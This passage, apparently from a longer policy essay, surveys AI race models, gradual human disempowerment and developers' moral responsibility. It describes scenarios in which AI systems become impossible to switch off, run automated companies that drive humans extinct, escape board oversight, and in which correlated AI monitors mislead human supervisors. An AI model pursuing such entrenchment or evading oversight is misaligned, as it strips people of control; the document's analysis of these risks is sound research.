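The main case has three firms, with *r* at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which makes the prize worth three times *B*. If *B* is 1, each firm expects a payoff of 2, from a one-third chance of a prize of 3, plus 1. Delaying by a month lowers a firm's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5 percent. Discounting adds 0.25 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. Since the firm's delay removes only a third of *V*, *V* has to be at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

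Under a common rule, a 0.25 percent reduction in cumulative hazard would be enough to justify a month's delay. A racing firm therefore turns down a delay that would lower the hazard by, say, 5 percent, although all three firms would gain if they delayed together. None of them has misjudged the danger or treated its own destruction lightly.

### From 69 months to 18

These thresholds lead to very different speeds. The first and last rows below compare a common rule with a race, and the two middle rows each remove one of the pressures that make firms race. (The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

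| | Smallest *V* that justifies another month | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate firms, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race in which each firm counts the full benefit of its caution | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

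The common rule almost stops capability research because a smaller cut would add little time. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a firm that slows down reaches each later stage with more chips. Cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of compute lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only about 22.

By the model's formulas, each firm's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race, even after discounting for the longer wait. A firm that slowed down alone would help much less, because its rivals would keep most of their speed.

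Much of the benefit comes from waiting for years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best it could achieve would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, which is well below 75 percent but still far above 6 percent.

The number of firms also matters a great deal in this model. Two firms would put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and have a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put in everything except the 5 percent set aside for safety and have an 81 percent chance. These figures assume that the number of firms doesn't change the industry's total hazard when all firms move at the same pace. If each new firm instead adds its own hazard, individual firms may slow down as more enter, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one firm to five.

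### Is it the prize or the shared danger?

The share of the excess danger that comes from competition for the prize, rather than from the externality, depends on which pressure one removes first. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the chance falls to 12 percent, which closes 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. If each firm instead counts the full benefit of its caution first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and competition for the prize accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent. Averaged over the two orders, competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

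The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A firm that counts only a third of the benefit of its caution needs three times as much benefit to offset any private loss. Because of the prize, a firm that delays loses 2.5 percent of its payoff, and the externality triples this to 7.5 percentage points of the racing threshold. Neither pressure alone would produce anything close to the full race.

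The answer also changes with the level of danger. Gan repeats the calculation for a race with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure from a 2022 forecast of AI takeover by the end of the century. A common rule would lower that chance to about 4 percent. Competition for the prize now accounts for 69 percent of the gap if one removes it first, 20 percent if second, and 44 percent on average, so on average the externality explains more of the excess danger than the prize does. The regret also shrinks, since by the same formulas each firm would gain only about a fifth from the common rule.

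If the danger is lower still, the case for slowing down weakens. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance of an AI catastrophe, although these estimates are not for a takeoff at full speed. If the chance at full speed were 5 percent, another month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.31 percent. That barely exceeds the 0.25 percent that a common rule requires, so firms agreeing on a joint pace would have little reason to slow down. This is an important limit on the first view, because reasonable firms can race, but they make a serious mistake by doing so only if the danger is substantial.

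### What survives when the inputs change

The figures of 75 and 6 percent are illustrative, not forecasts. Four of the main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project dated August 2026. It describes three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. That chance falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

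The 40 percent figure matters a lot because it determines how much a month of safety research is worth. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would reduce the danger by as much as the assessors and the cap would. The AI Futures Project did not equate the two. If developers learned nothing from safety research during a delay, *V* would be negative, and firms would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

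The model does not predict the speed of the race either, because Gan assumes that racing firms put half their compute into capability research and then sets κ so that this is their best choice. Competition for the prize therefore accounts for whatever part of the assumed speed the other pressures can't explain. Its large share of the racing threshold mostly results from this method, and gives little independent evidence that prizes drive real companies.

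One can instead vary κ and let the firms change their speed. At half its value, they use 8 percent of their compute for capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. At twice its value, they go as fast as they can and the chance is 81 percent. Under the common rule, the chance is 6 percent in both cases, because the rule does not depend on head starts. In the main case, a firm a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time. There is little evidence about κ in the real market. OpenAI had a long head start with ChatGPT, yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's in 2026, which suggests that customers do switch. But the prize in the model is leadership at the end of the takeoff, when a lead might last longer.

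If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent research a stable choice. A faster takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so staying at any stage is more dangerous and delay adds less safety. If κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff at the reference speed lasts nine months, the firms race as fast as they can, and the chance of catastrophe is 77 percent, against 10 percent under a common rule. If it lasts 36 months, the exact speeds change but the gap is still wide, at 66 percent against 4 percent.

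The comparison of thresholds holds up best, and it is simple algebra. With two or more firms and a positive discount rate, *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π is always greater than *r*. So if delay makes the outcome safer, and adds more safety the faster firms are going, firms that choose separately will go faster than they would if they chose together. This result doesn't depend on the 75 percent figure or on a particular value for the prize. Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same broad conclusion with different models. Their agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because all three models assume a large reward for being first.

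The firms in Gan's model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, although customers use 45 percent of their compute. Including that revenue could change the result in either direction. A firm that slowed its research could sell more compute and keep earning while it waited, so delay would cost it less. But a firm may need the revenue from better models to meet its infrastructure commitments, which would make an extra month of delay more expensive even if it wanted to be careful.

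Firms in the model also choose their speed once and never react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead models two firms that earn profits continuously and can change their speed in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the firms are in danger whenever their capabilities get ahead of it. Racing can still be an equilibrium, even if safety advances almost as fast as the maximum rate for capabilities. Pacing can also be an equilibrium. The leader then stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. In Gan's summary, low risk allows a perpetual race, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Firms that can watch and respond to each other may therefore stop a very dangerous race that they would continue if they had to set their speeds in advance.

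## The view that harm can build up through the system as a whole

In the race models, catastrophe comes from one firm's own AI, and that firm could have reduced the danger by going slower. Other researchers think serious harm could occur even if every AI system passed its safety tests and did what its owner asked. A company that lets an AI system run its purchasing may save money and endanger nobody. But if most companies, banks and government offices do the same, people may no longer be able to control the economy or the state, or one fault may stop all these organizations at once.

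### Why delegation spreads

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a process that starts with small decisions about how much to delegate. In its example, a company has an AI system write advertisements from detailed instructions, and staff check the results. After a year without problems, the checks look wasteful, so the company just asks for a new campaign based on what worked before. Later it may give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. The company bases each step on the system's good record, and companies that refuse to take these steps lose business to those that do.

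If firms that delegate freely to AI grow faster than others, a whole industry can change even if no manager changes policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these firms produce 10 percent of an industry's output and grow 30 percent a year, while firms that keep people in charge produce the other 90 percent and grow 10 percent a year. The delegating firms would produce half the output after about 13 years and 90 percent after about 26. The change would probably be faster in practice, because cautious firms can copy successful ones.

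*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, treats this as natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin held occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers build many different systems, they base new ones on the most successful old ones, and customers use some far more than others. The traits that spread are those that keep a system in use, and these traits may not be good for people. Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it expands an AI system's influence at people's expense, whether or not the system aims to do so. A system that a power grid can't run without has a selfish trait, because nobody will want to switch it off.

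People choose which AI systems to use, and they can reject one that deceives them or gets them sued. The *Overview* replies that buyers tend to choose what is convenient now, and that companies choose whatever competes best. It cites OpenAI, which gave up its purely nonprofit structure in 2019 to raise money. That is an example of competition changing a developer, but it is weak evidence about which traits AI systems will acquire. Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits selection will favor either. If buyers can detect a harmful trait and would suffer the harm themselves, competition should select against it. The danger is greatest when the harm is hard to detect or falls on someone other than the buyer.

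### A web of automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story about how this could lead to what he calls the production web. One version goes as follows.

| What happens | Why the choice looks reasonable | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt software that does managers' work | It makes more profitable decisions, and companies without it fall behind | Day-to-day management |
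| Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade with one another | They agree deals faster than companies run by people | Their place as necessary trading partners |
| Companies replace almost all their workers | Machines are faster and cheaper, and the workers get generous payments | Their jobs |
| Some banks automate too | Slow banks can't keep up with the transactions | Much of their ability to follow the money |
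| Some countries loosen their rules, and others follow | Their economies boom, while strict countries fall behind | Control through regulation |
| Boards and governments leave the companies running | Goods are cheap, courts see no harm to consumers, and a shutdown could mean civil war | Their last chance to stop |

The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, until humans die out, though nobody in the story wants this. The most doubtful step is that governments loosen the rules for companies whose activities they already struggle to track. A reasonable government might still do so if it expected the companies to move abroad otherwise.

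In another version of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the companies switch from banks to digital currencies, but the ending is the same each time. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, fixing or closing one company would achieve little, because another would take over its role. The remedy would have to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

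Critics reply that the story contains an ordinary technical failure. An AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would warn them that the company was destroying their air and water, and would spend some of its profits on protecting them. Competition may force a company to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. Defenders answer that the board may have told the AI to stop consulting it, because meetings slowed the company down. Each shortcut like this takes away only a little of the board's influence, but the losses can compound. If each of 10,000 shortcuts left the board with 99.99 percent of the influence it had before, and it never regained any, it would end up with 37 percent of its original influence.

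How quickly competition squeezes out companies that protect people depends largely on how much advantage rivals gain by ignoring people's interests. In the growth example above, suppose a delegating firm gives up one percentage point of growth to protect people. After 26 years, it would still be 82 percent as large as a rival that did not. Competition would squeeze it out quickly only if protecting people reduced growth by far more, or if a small lead let rivals take resources by force.

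### When institutions need people less

People could also lose control without any shortage of air or water. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people's work, so they have to take people's interests into account. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60 percent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money to spend. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can harm them.

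If AI systems do most of this work, that dependence weakens. People earn less, so companies have less reason to make things for them. The state collects more of its taxes from AI companies and less from citizens, so it has less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue and can more easily ignore their populations. Automated police and surveillance would also leave fewer officials who could refuse an order. AI systems could produce most of what people read and watch, and become many people's friends and advisers, which would give people less influence over what their society values.

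Each change can speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money lobbying for more of it. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have much less say. If people's spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, their share of the economy would fall by four fifths. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

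### Whether owners, voters and leaders could correct course

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed response to the paper, points out that losing wages is different from losing wealth. If AI systems own nothing themselves, all the income they produce goes to the people who own them, and governments could tax that income and share it out. The response accepts that most people might lose power to a small group of business owners and officials. But it doubts that this group would lose power too, because its members would be few enough to coordinate and could ask reliable AI advisers what was about to happen. If developers had made AI systems reliably do what people want, the response guesses that disempowerment of everyone would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong aims.

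Defenders of the original argument reply that legal ownership may not bring real control. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say over how the government spends them. Property also depends on enforcement by a state that may stop needing its citizens. Wages give people some protection, since someone who loses their savings can still earn a living. Critics answer that the British monarchy's history looks more like a sudden takeover followed by concessions than a gradual, unnoticed loss of power. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and later kings gave up powers partly because they feared the same fate.

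According to the response, people could also deal with these problems as they appeared, with help from AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. They propose taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions and faster democratic processes, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

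Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual harm for including only feedback that makes things worse. People also form movements, oppose new technologies and change their minds about them, and societies under strain rarely move towards disaster without resisting. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are an early example of such resistance. This criticism is a little too sweeping, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail, but they give little evidence about how strong it would be. Jedlička does not expect a smooth correction. He suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause a sudden break in society, so conflict might interrupt the gradual decline and also do great damage.

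### Attempts to measure the loss of influence

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test for because, in its relative form, people could be prosperous and content while it happened. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of new laws, and how effectively democratic processes still influence policy. No one has established what level of any of these would be dangerous. A falling labour share could also result from ordinary automation that leaves voters as powerful as before.

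The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. In some, users asked Claude to write romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

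Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from conversations users submitted as feedback, so it may partly reflect a change in who submitted them. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, which supports the worry about selection, because a developer that trained its models on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. But Sharma and colleagues usually could not observe what users did afterwards, and chat transcripts provide little evidence of whether companies and governments need people less.

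Other researchers are working on more exact definitions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) subtracts what a person can expect to achieve under an AI adviser's influence from what they could have achieved alone, judging both by the person's original goals. A positive result means a loss of control, and good advice lowers the result. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. An assistant that helps one person can reduce a bystander's score even if every outcome the bystander might want remains possible, because the bystander can no longer bring those outcomes about. This is close to relative disempowerment on a very small scale. Applying the measure to a whole country would require knowing what would have happened if millions of people had acted differently.

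### How failures spread

The sociologist Charles Perrow described a faster way for harm to build up in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems have parts that interact in ways their operators did not foresee, and are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another with little time or slack to step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems normal because they follow from the design, even when nobody is unusually careless. Extra safety devices can help, but they also add parts that may interact in unexpected ways. Automated trading is tightly coupled. In the 2010 flash crash, according to the *Overview*, a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes. The market soon recovered, which many physical systems could not do.

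Economists who study banking crises model two main ways that trouble spreads. A bank that fails can pass losses to its lenders, as could happen with the guaranteed debts behind AI data centres. Banks that own the same assets can also get into trouble together, even if they have never dealt with one another. Links between banks help absorb small losses by spreading them, but a large enough loss can bring down the whole group. AI could create both kinds of connection in other industries, since many firms may use the same model and depend on one another's services.

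In a hypothetical example, ten firms process a city's payments. Each handles 10 units of work a day and has room for 15. If some fail, the others share their work equally. The remaining firms can absorb three failures, which raise their load to 14.3 units each, but a fourth would raise it to 16.7, so they would fail too and payments would stop. Each firm has its own AI system, which fails on 1 percent of days, independently of the others, and every firm recovers overnight. A new system then comes on the market. It fails on only 0.5 percent of days, but when it does, it fails at every firm that uses it.

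| Firms using the new system | Average time between citywide breakdowns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,370 years |
| 1 | 1,700 years |
| 2 | 190 years |
| 3 | 8 years |
| 4 | 200 days |

The first firm to switch makes the city slightly safer. The fourth firm to switch halves the failure rate of its own system but makes citywide breakdowns about 15 times as frequent. It still gains by switching, because it now stops work on about 0.5 percent of days instead of 1 percent. The harm falls on the six firms that kept their old systems, which now stop work on about 1.5 percent of days. This is an externality, even though no firm has cut corners. A regulator that tested each firm separately would conclude that the new system was an improvement.

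Spare capacity would help. If every firm had room for 17 units, the group could survive four failures, and breakdowns would happen about once every nine years. But a firm that alone added the extra room would gain almost nothing, because the other five would still fail and leave it with all 100 units. A shared rule on spare capacity could therefore make everyone safer. Real firms can also keep backup systems or postpone less urgent work, and the maker of a shared model can fix a fault for all its users at once.

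Adding another AI system to check the first may not help if both use the same model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that such systems can make the same mistake with high confidence, which looks to a human supervisor like several independent checks agreeing.

### Slow and sudden catastrophe

Slow harm can lead to sudden harm, although researchers often contrast it with a sudden loss of control to a powerful AI. Jedlička describes a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The risk rises for years before the collapse, much as the city's payments keep working on most days after the fourth firm switches. According to Chan and colleagues, the gradual automation of government work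 can also make a sudden coup easier, because anyone trying to seize power needs fewer people to cooperate.

Speed still matters because it determines how much time people have to respond. In another of Critch's stories, two countries set up systems that retaliate automatically against any attack, and a single false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. A slower war would give peacemakers more chances to step in. Slow economic change also leaves time for elections, lawsuits and new rules, but it may never produce a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the effort to manage gradual loss of control would have to come after deployment, for instance by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

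Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in such a scenario needs its own evidence. Showing that people will permanently lose power requires evidence that they hand important decisions to AI, that they lose real influence as a result, and that they cannot realistically regain it. The evidence gets weaker at each step. Companies already delegate a great deal of work to AI, and the study of Claude conversations gives limited evidence that some individuals may be losing influence over their own choices. The claim that people could not take authority back still rests on theory and historical comparison.

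## The view that the race is a choice and particular people answer for it

In Critch's story of automated companies, closing one company achieves little because another takes over its role. But far fewer people decide how fast frontier AI develops. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Critics of the phrase "no bad actor" think members of such a small group cannot blame the structure of the race for what they do.

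Zwetsloot and Dafoe's suggestion that one agent's behaviour often makes little difference to the risk is doubtful in an industry as concentrated as AI. One motorist among 100 million can stop driving without noticeably improving the air, but in Gan's model of the AI race, going from three firms to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 53 percent. Gan assumes that all firms are equally careful, and a developer defending its place in the race would say that real firms are not.

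### Whether fast players are in a race

Grace argues that AI companies' behavior shows that they believe moving fast is in their interest, and that they could be wrong. Grace is answering people who often say that the companies are obviously racing, since they say so and move as fast as they can. Grace compares the companies to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, and to rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid of being last, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Whether the companies are right matters because people cite the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on agreement with rivals, and both justifications require that moving fast really is in the companies' interest.

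Grace also doubts that every valuable technology gets built. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, although these might make them more competitive, and they did not explicitly coordinate this restraint. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that people can hold back, but none of these technologies already had paying customers on the scale that AI does.

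Another difficulty is that Grace's simplest games give both players the same payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that may differ in strength. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while pausing makes a state safer but slower. If the catastrophe would be severe enough, both pause. If it would be somewhat less severe and one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing for a small chance to overtake it. Both are most tempted to sprint when they are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium can serve each state's own interest, but concede that the scope for one currently looks limited. A laggard that races under these conditions understands its incentives correctly, so any objection to its choice has to be moral.

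### Who gains from talk of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. A race requires at least two competitors, but he finds that almost all the strong talk of a race comes from the West, often from people who gain investment or looser regulation from it. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his argument at length.

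Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official came to see this as a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. People have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to stay ahead of China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

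People can profit from a true claim, however, and Transformer accepts that some who make this one sincerely believe it. Whether China is racing is a separate question. In The Wire China in September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke pointed out that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and were mostly trying to spread AI through the economy. Sceptics of this view cite Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* treats the idea that China was not racing as a failed prediction. One writer who had questioned the race replied there that the evidence for it was thin at the time. A 793-page report cited as evidence that China was racing mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always while recommending that the United States race to build it.

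If the main race is between American companies, the incentives in the earlier payoff table still apply. But one government could impose rules on all the companies, which makes the race look more like something officials have chosen to permit than something inevitable.

### How a belief can start a race

Talk of a race can also help to cause one. In the stag hunt described earlier, a firm slows down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will slow down too is above two thirds. Suppose two firms each put that chance at 80 percent, so both go slowly. Warnings about reckless competitors then lower both estimates to 60 percent. Both firms speed up, and each sees the other's speed as proof that the warnings were right, although the technology and the payoffs haven't changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the warnings would change nothing, because both firms would already be racing. The charge that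 talk starts races is therefore strongest if Grace is right about the payoffs.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes the same process between states as a security dilemma. Each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, and each round gives both new evidence that the race is real. Transformer reports a small example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

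The larger effect is less certain. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, yet Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judge that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The warnings have plainly influenced American policy, but they have not yet turned China into the opponent Americans feared.

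### What people do together

A developer could accept all of this and still say that its own choice makes no difference, because others would soon build the same systems. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If harming someone meant only making them worse off than they would otherwise be, neither shooter would have harmed him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He identifies the people who together do the harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

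By this reasoning, if three developers each build a system that would have caused the same disaster, none can excuse itself by pointing to the other two. A low probability of disaster doesn't excuse them either, since Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Another of Parfit's cases is more favorable to developers. Someone tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second person knows this and can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person acts rightly. The poisoned man is no worse off, someone else lives, and the second person would have had no reason to act without the poison.

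A developer that says "if we stop, a less careful rival leads" puts itself in the second person's position. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety that considers superintelligence inevitable and therefore wants its own side to build it. Some philosophers would reject this defence even if the facts supported it. Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone more zealous. Williams thought George's own part in the work matters morally, and that comparing the outcomes does not settle what he should do.

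### When the "less careful rival" defence holds

The defence is a prediction that the world is safer with the developer in the race than out of it. To test that with invented figures, suppose a careful developer's system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's would have a 20 percent chance. If both stay in the race, each is equally likely to lead, and only the leader's system matters. Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption.

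| Assumption | Risk if the careful developer stays | Risk if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The figures above | 15% | 20% |
| Its own system has a 16% risk | 18% | 20% |
| Its presence makes both firms hurry, raising each one's risk by half | 22.5% | 20% |
| If it left, there is a 40% chance that the rival would stop too | 15% | 12% |

In the first row, the defence succeeds because staying halves the risk whenever the careful developer wins. It fails if the developer's presence raises both firms' risk by more than a third, or by more than a ninth with the smaller safety difference in the second row. On the first row's figures, it also fails if there is more than a 25 percent chance that the rival would also leave if the developer left, and that nobody would replace them.

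Developers are poor judges of their own safety advantage. If two companies each say that the other is less careful, at least one is wrong, and each has a financial reason to believe it is the more careful one. Being more careful than a rival may not be enough either. Grace argues that a well-meaning winner achieves little if it does not know how to make its system safe, especially if racing has left it less time to find out.

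Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader's progress often speeds up its competitors. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so the timing does not prove that o1 led to R1. Anthropic has more direct evidence that a careful developer can speed up its rivals by selling a good product. It identified more than 16 million exchanges in which DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to train models on the answers of Anthropic's own model.

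Anthropic is also the best-known real example of the defence. According to Transformer, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found it. It now earns more than OpenAI. Its founding may have made the industry safer, by giving careful people influence over the leading models, or more dangerous, by adding a strong competitor. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so any judgement about whether the defence holds in this case is an estimate.

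Besides staying in the race or leaving it, a developer can shift effort from capabilities to safety. Grace modeled this choice for a developer whose opponent puts everything into capabilities. If the developer works only on safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 percent to zero, but its opponent gets half the benefit of the safety work. Grace's other assumptions included a fairly low chance of doom and an opponent somewhat more likely to misuse success. Under these assumptions, the developer still did best by putting all its effort into safety, because a safer victory for its opponent was worth more than an unsafe victory of its own. Grace warns that the model is crude, and a real opponent might ignore the safety work it received.

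### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a different way to think about a developer whose defence succeeds. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness. The flat Sandy can find is far from her work, she needs a car to get there, and she cannot afford the deposit of three months' rent. No landlord or official has treated her unfairly. Young argues that everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain such a system shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, even though they are not to blame for it. In her view, people who have more power over the system or benefit more from it should generally do more.

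So even a developer that is right to stay in the race should try to end it. It can publish what it knows about the danger, let outsiders check its safety claims and support limits that would bind its rivals too. Signing statements such as *Pacing the Frontier* is a start. A developer that fights those limits undermines its own defence, because it cannot credibly blame an unrestrained rival while working to keep that rival unrestrained. In 2024, for instance, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, funded a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. The campaign warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Opponents who sincerely think a bill is badly written should be able to name a common limit they would accept.

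Young's approach suits customers, pension savers and junior engineers better than it suits chief executives. Her examples involve so many people that singling out a few would be misleading, but the executives who set release dates and research budgets are few and well informed. Young does not excuse individuals who commit identifiable wrongs. Martha Nussbaum goes further in a foreword to the book, objecting that people who ignore a duty to change a system eventually deserve blame for ignoring it.

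Those who see the race as a choice can agree that nobody intends harm and that many developers reason well, although Grace suspects that some misjudge their own interests. But they deny that this leaves nobody morally at fault. A developer that can show outsiders why its presence lowers the risk, and that supports limits on itself and its rivals, has a serious answer to this charge. If it knows the danger and its only defense is that someone else would have gone ahead, it is taking a reckless gamble with other people's lives.

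## The view that competition is safe or protective

A developer accused of risking other people's lives might argue that competition limits the risk. On this view, organisations adopt new technology slowly, so society has time to adapt. Careless firms lose customers and get sued, and rivals stop any one company from becoming too powerful. If firms also published everything they learned, they would have little reason to race. Each of these arguments can be right even if the others are wrong.

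### Slow adoption

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. Researchers invent a method, then companies build products with it, and people and organisations learn to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the risks come mainly from use, so faster progress in the laboratory does not necessarily bring sudden danger.

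For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings, training and working methods around production lines. AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic's software for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which improved its test results but came too late to help in practice. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with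 less. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, its owner would withdraw it long before letting it run a factory. In Hendrycks's advertising example, the company also relies on a good record, but it drops its checks as that record grows.

AI developers, however, are unusual adopters. Their main product is software, much of which they can test automatically, and they can use a new model themselves without first persuading a customer such as a hospital to adopt it. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering looked modest. About a year later, AI was writing most of the approved code at Anthropic. That share shows how quickly a developer can change its own work, though it doesn't measure productivity. A model could therefore become dangerous inside the company that built it while most customers were still learning to use the previous one.

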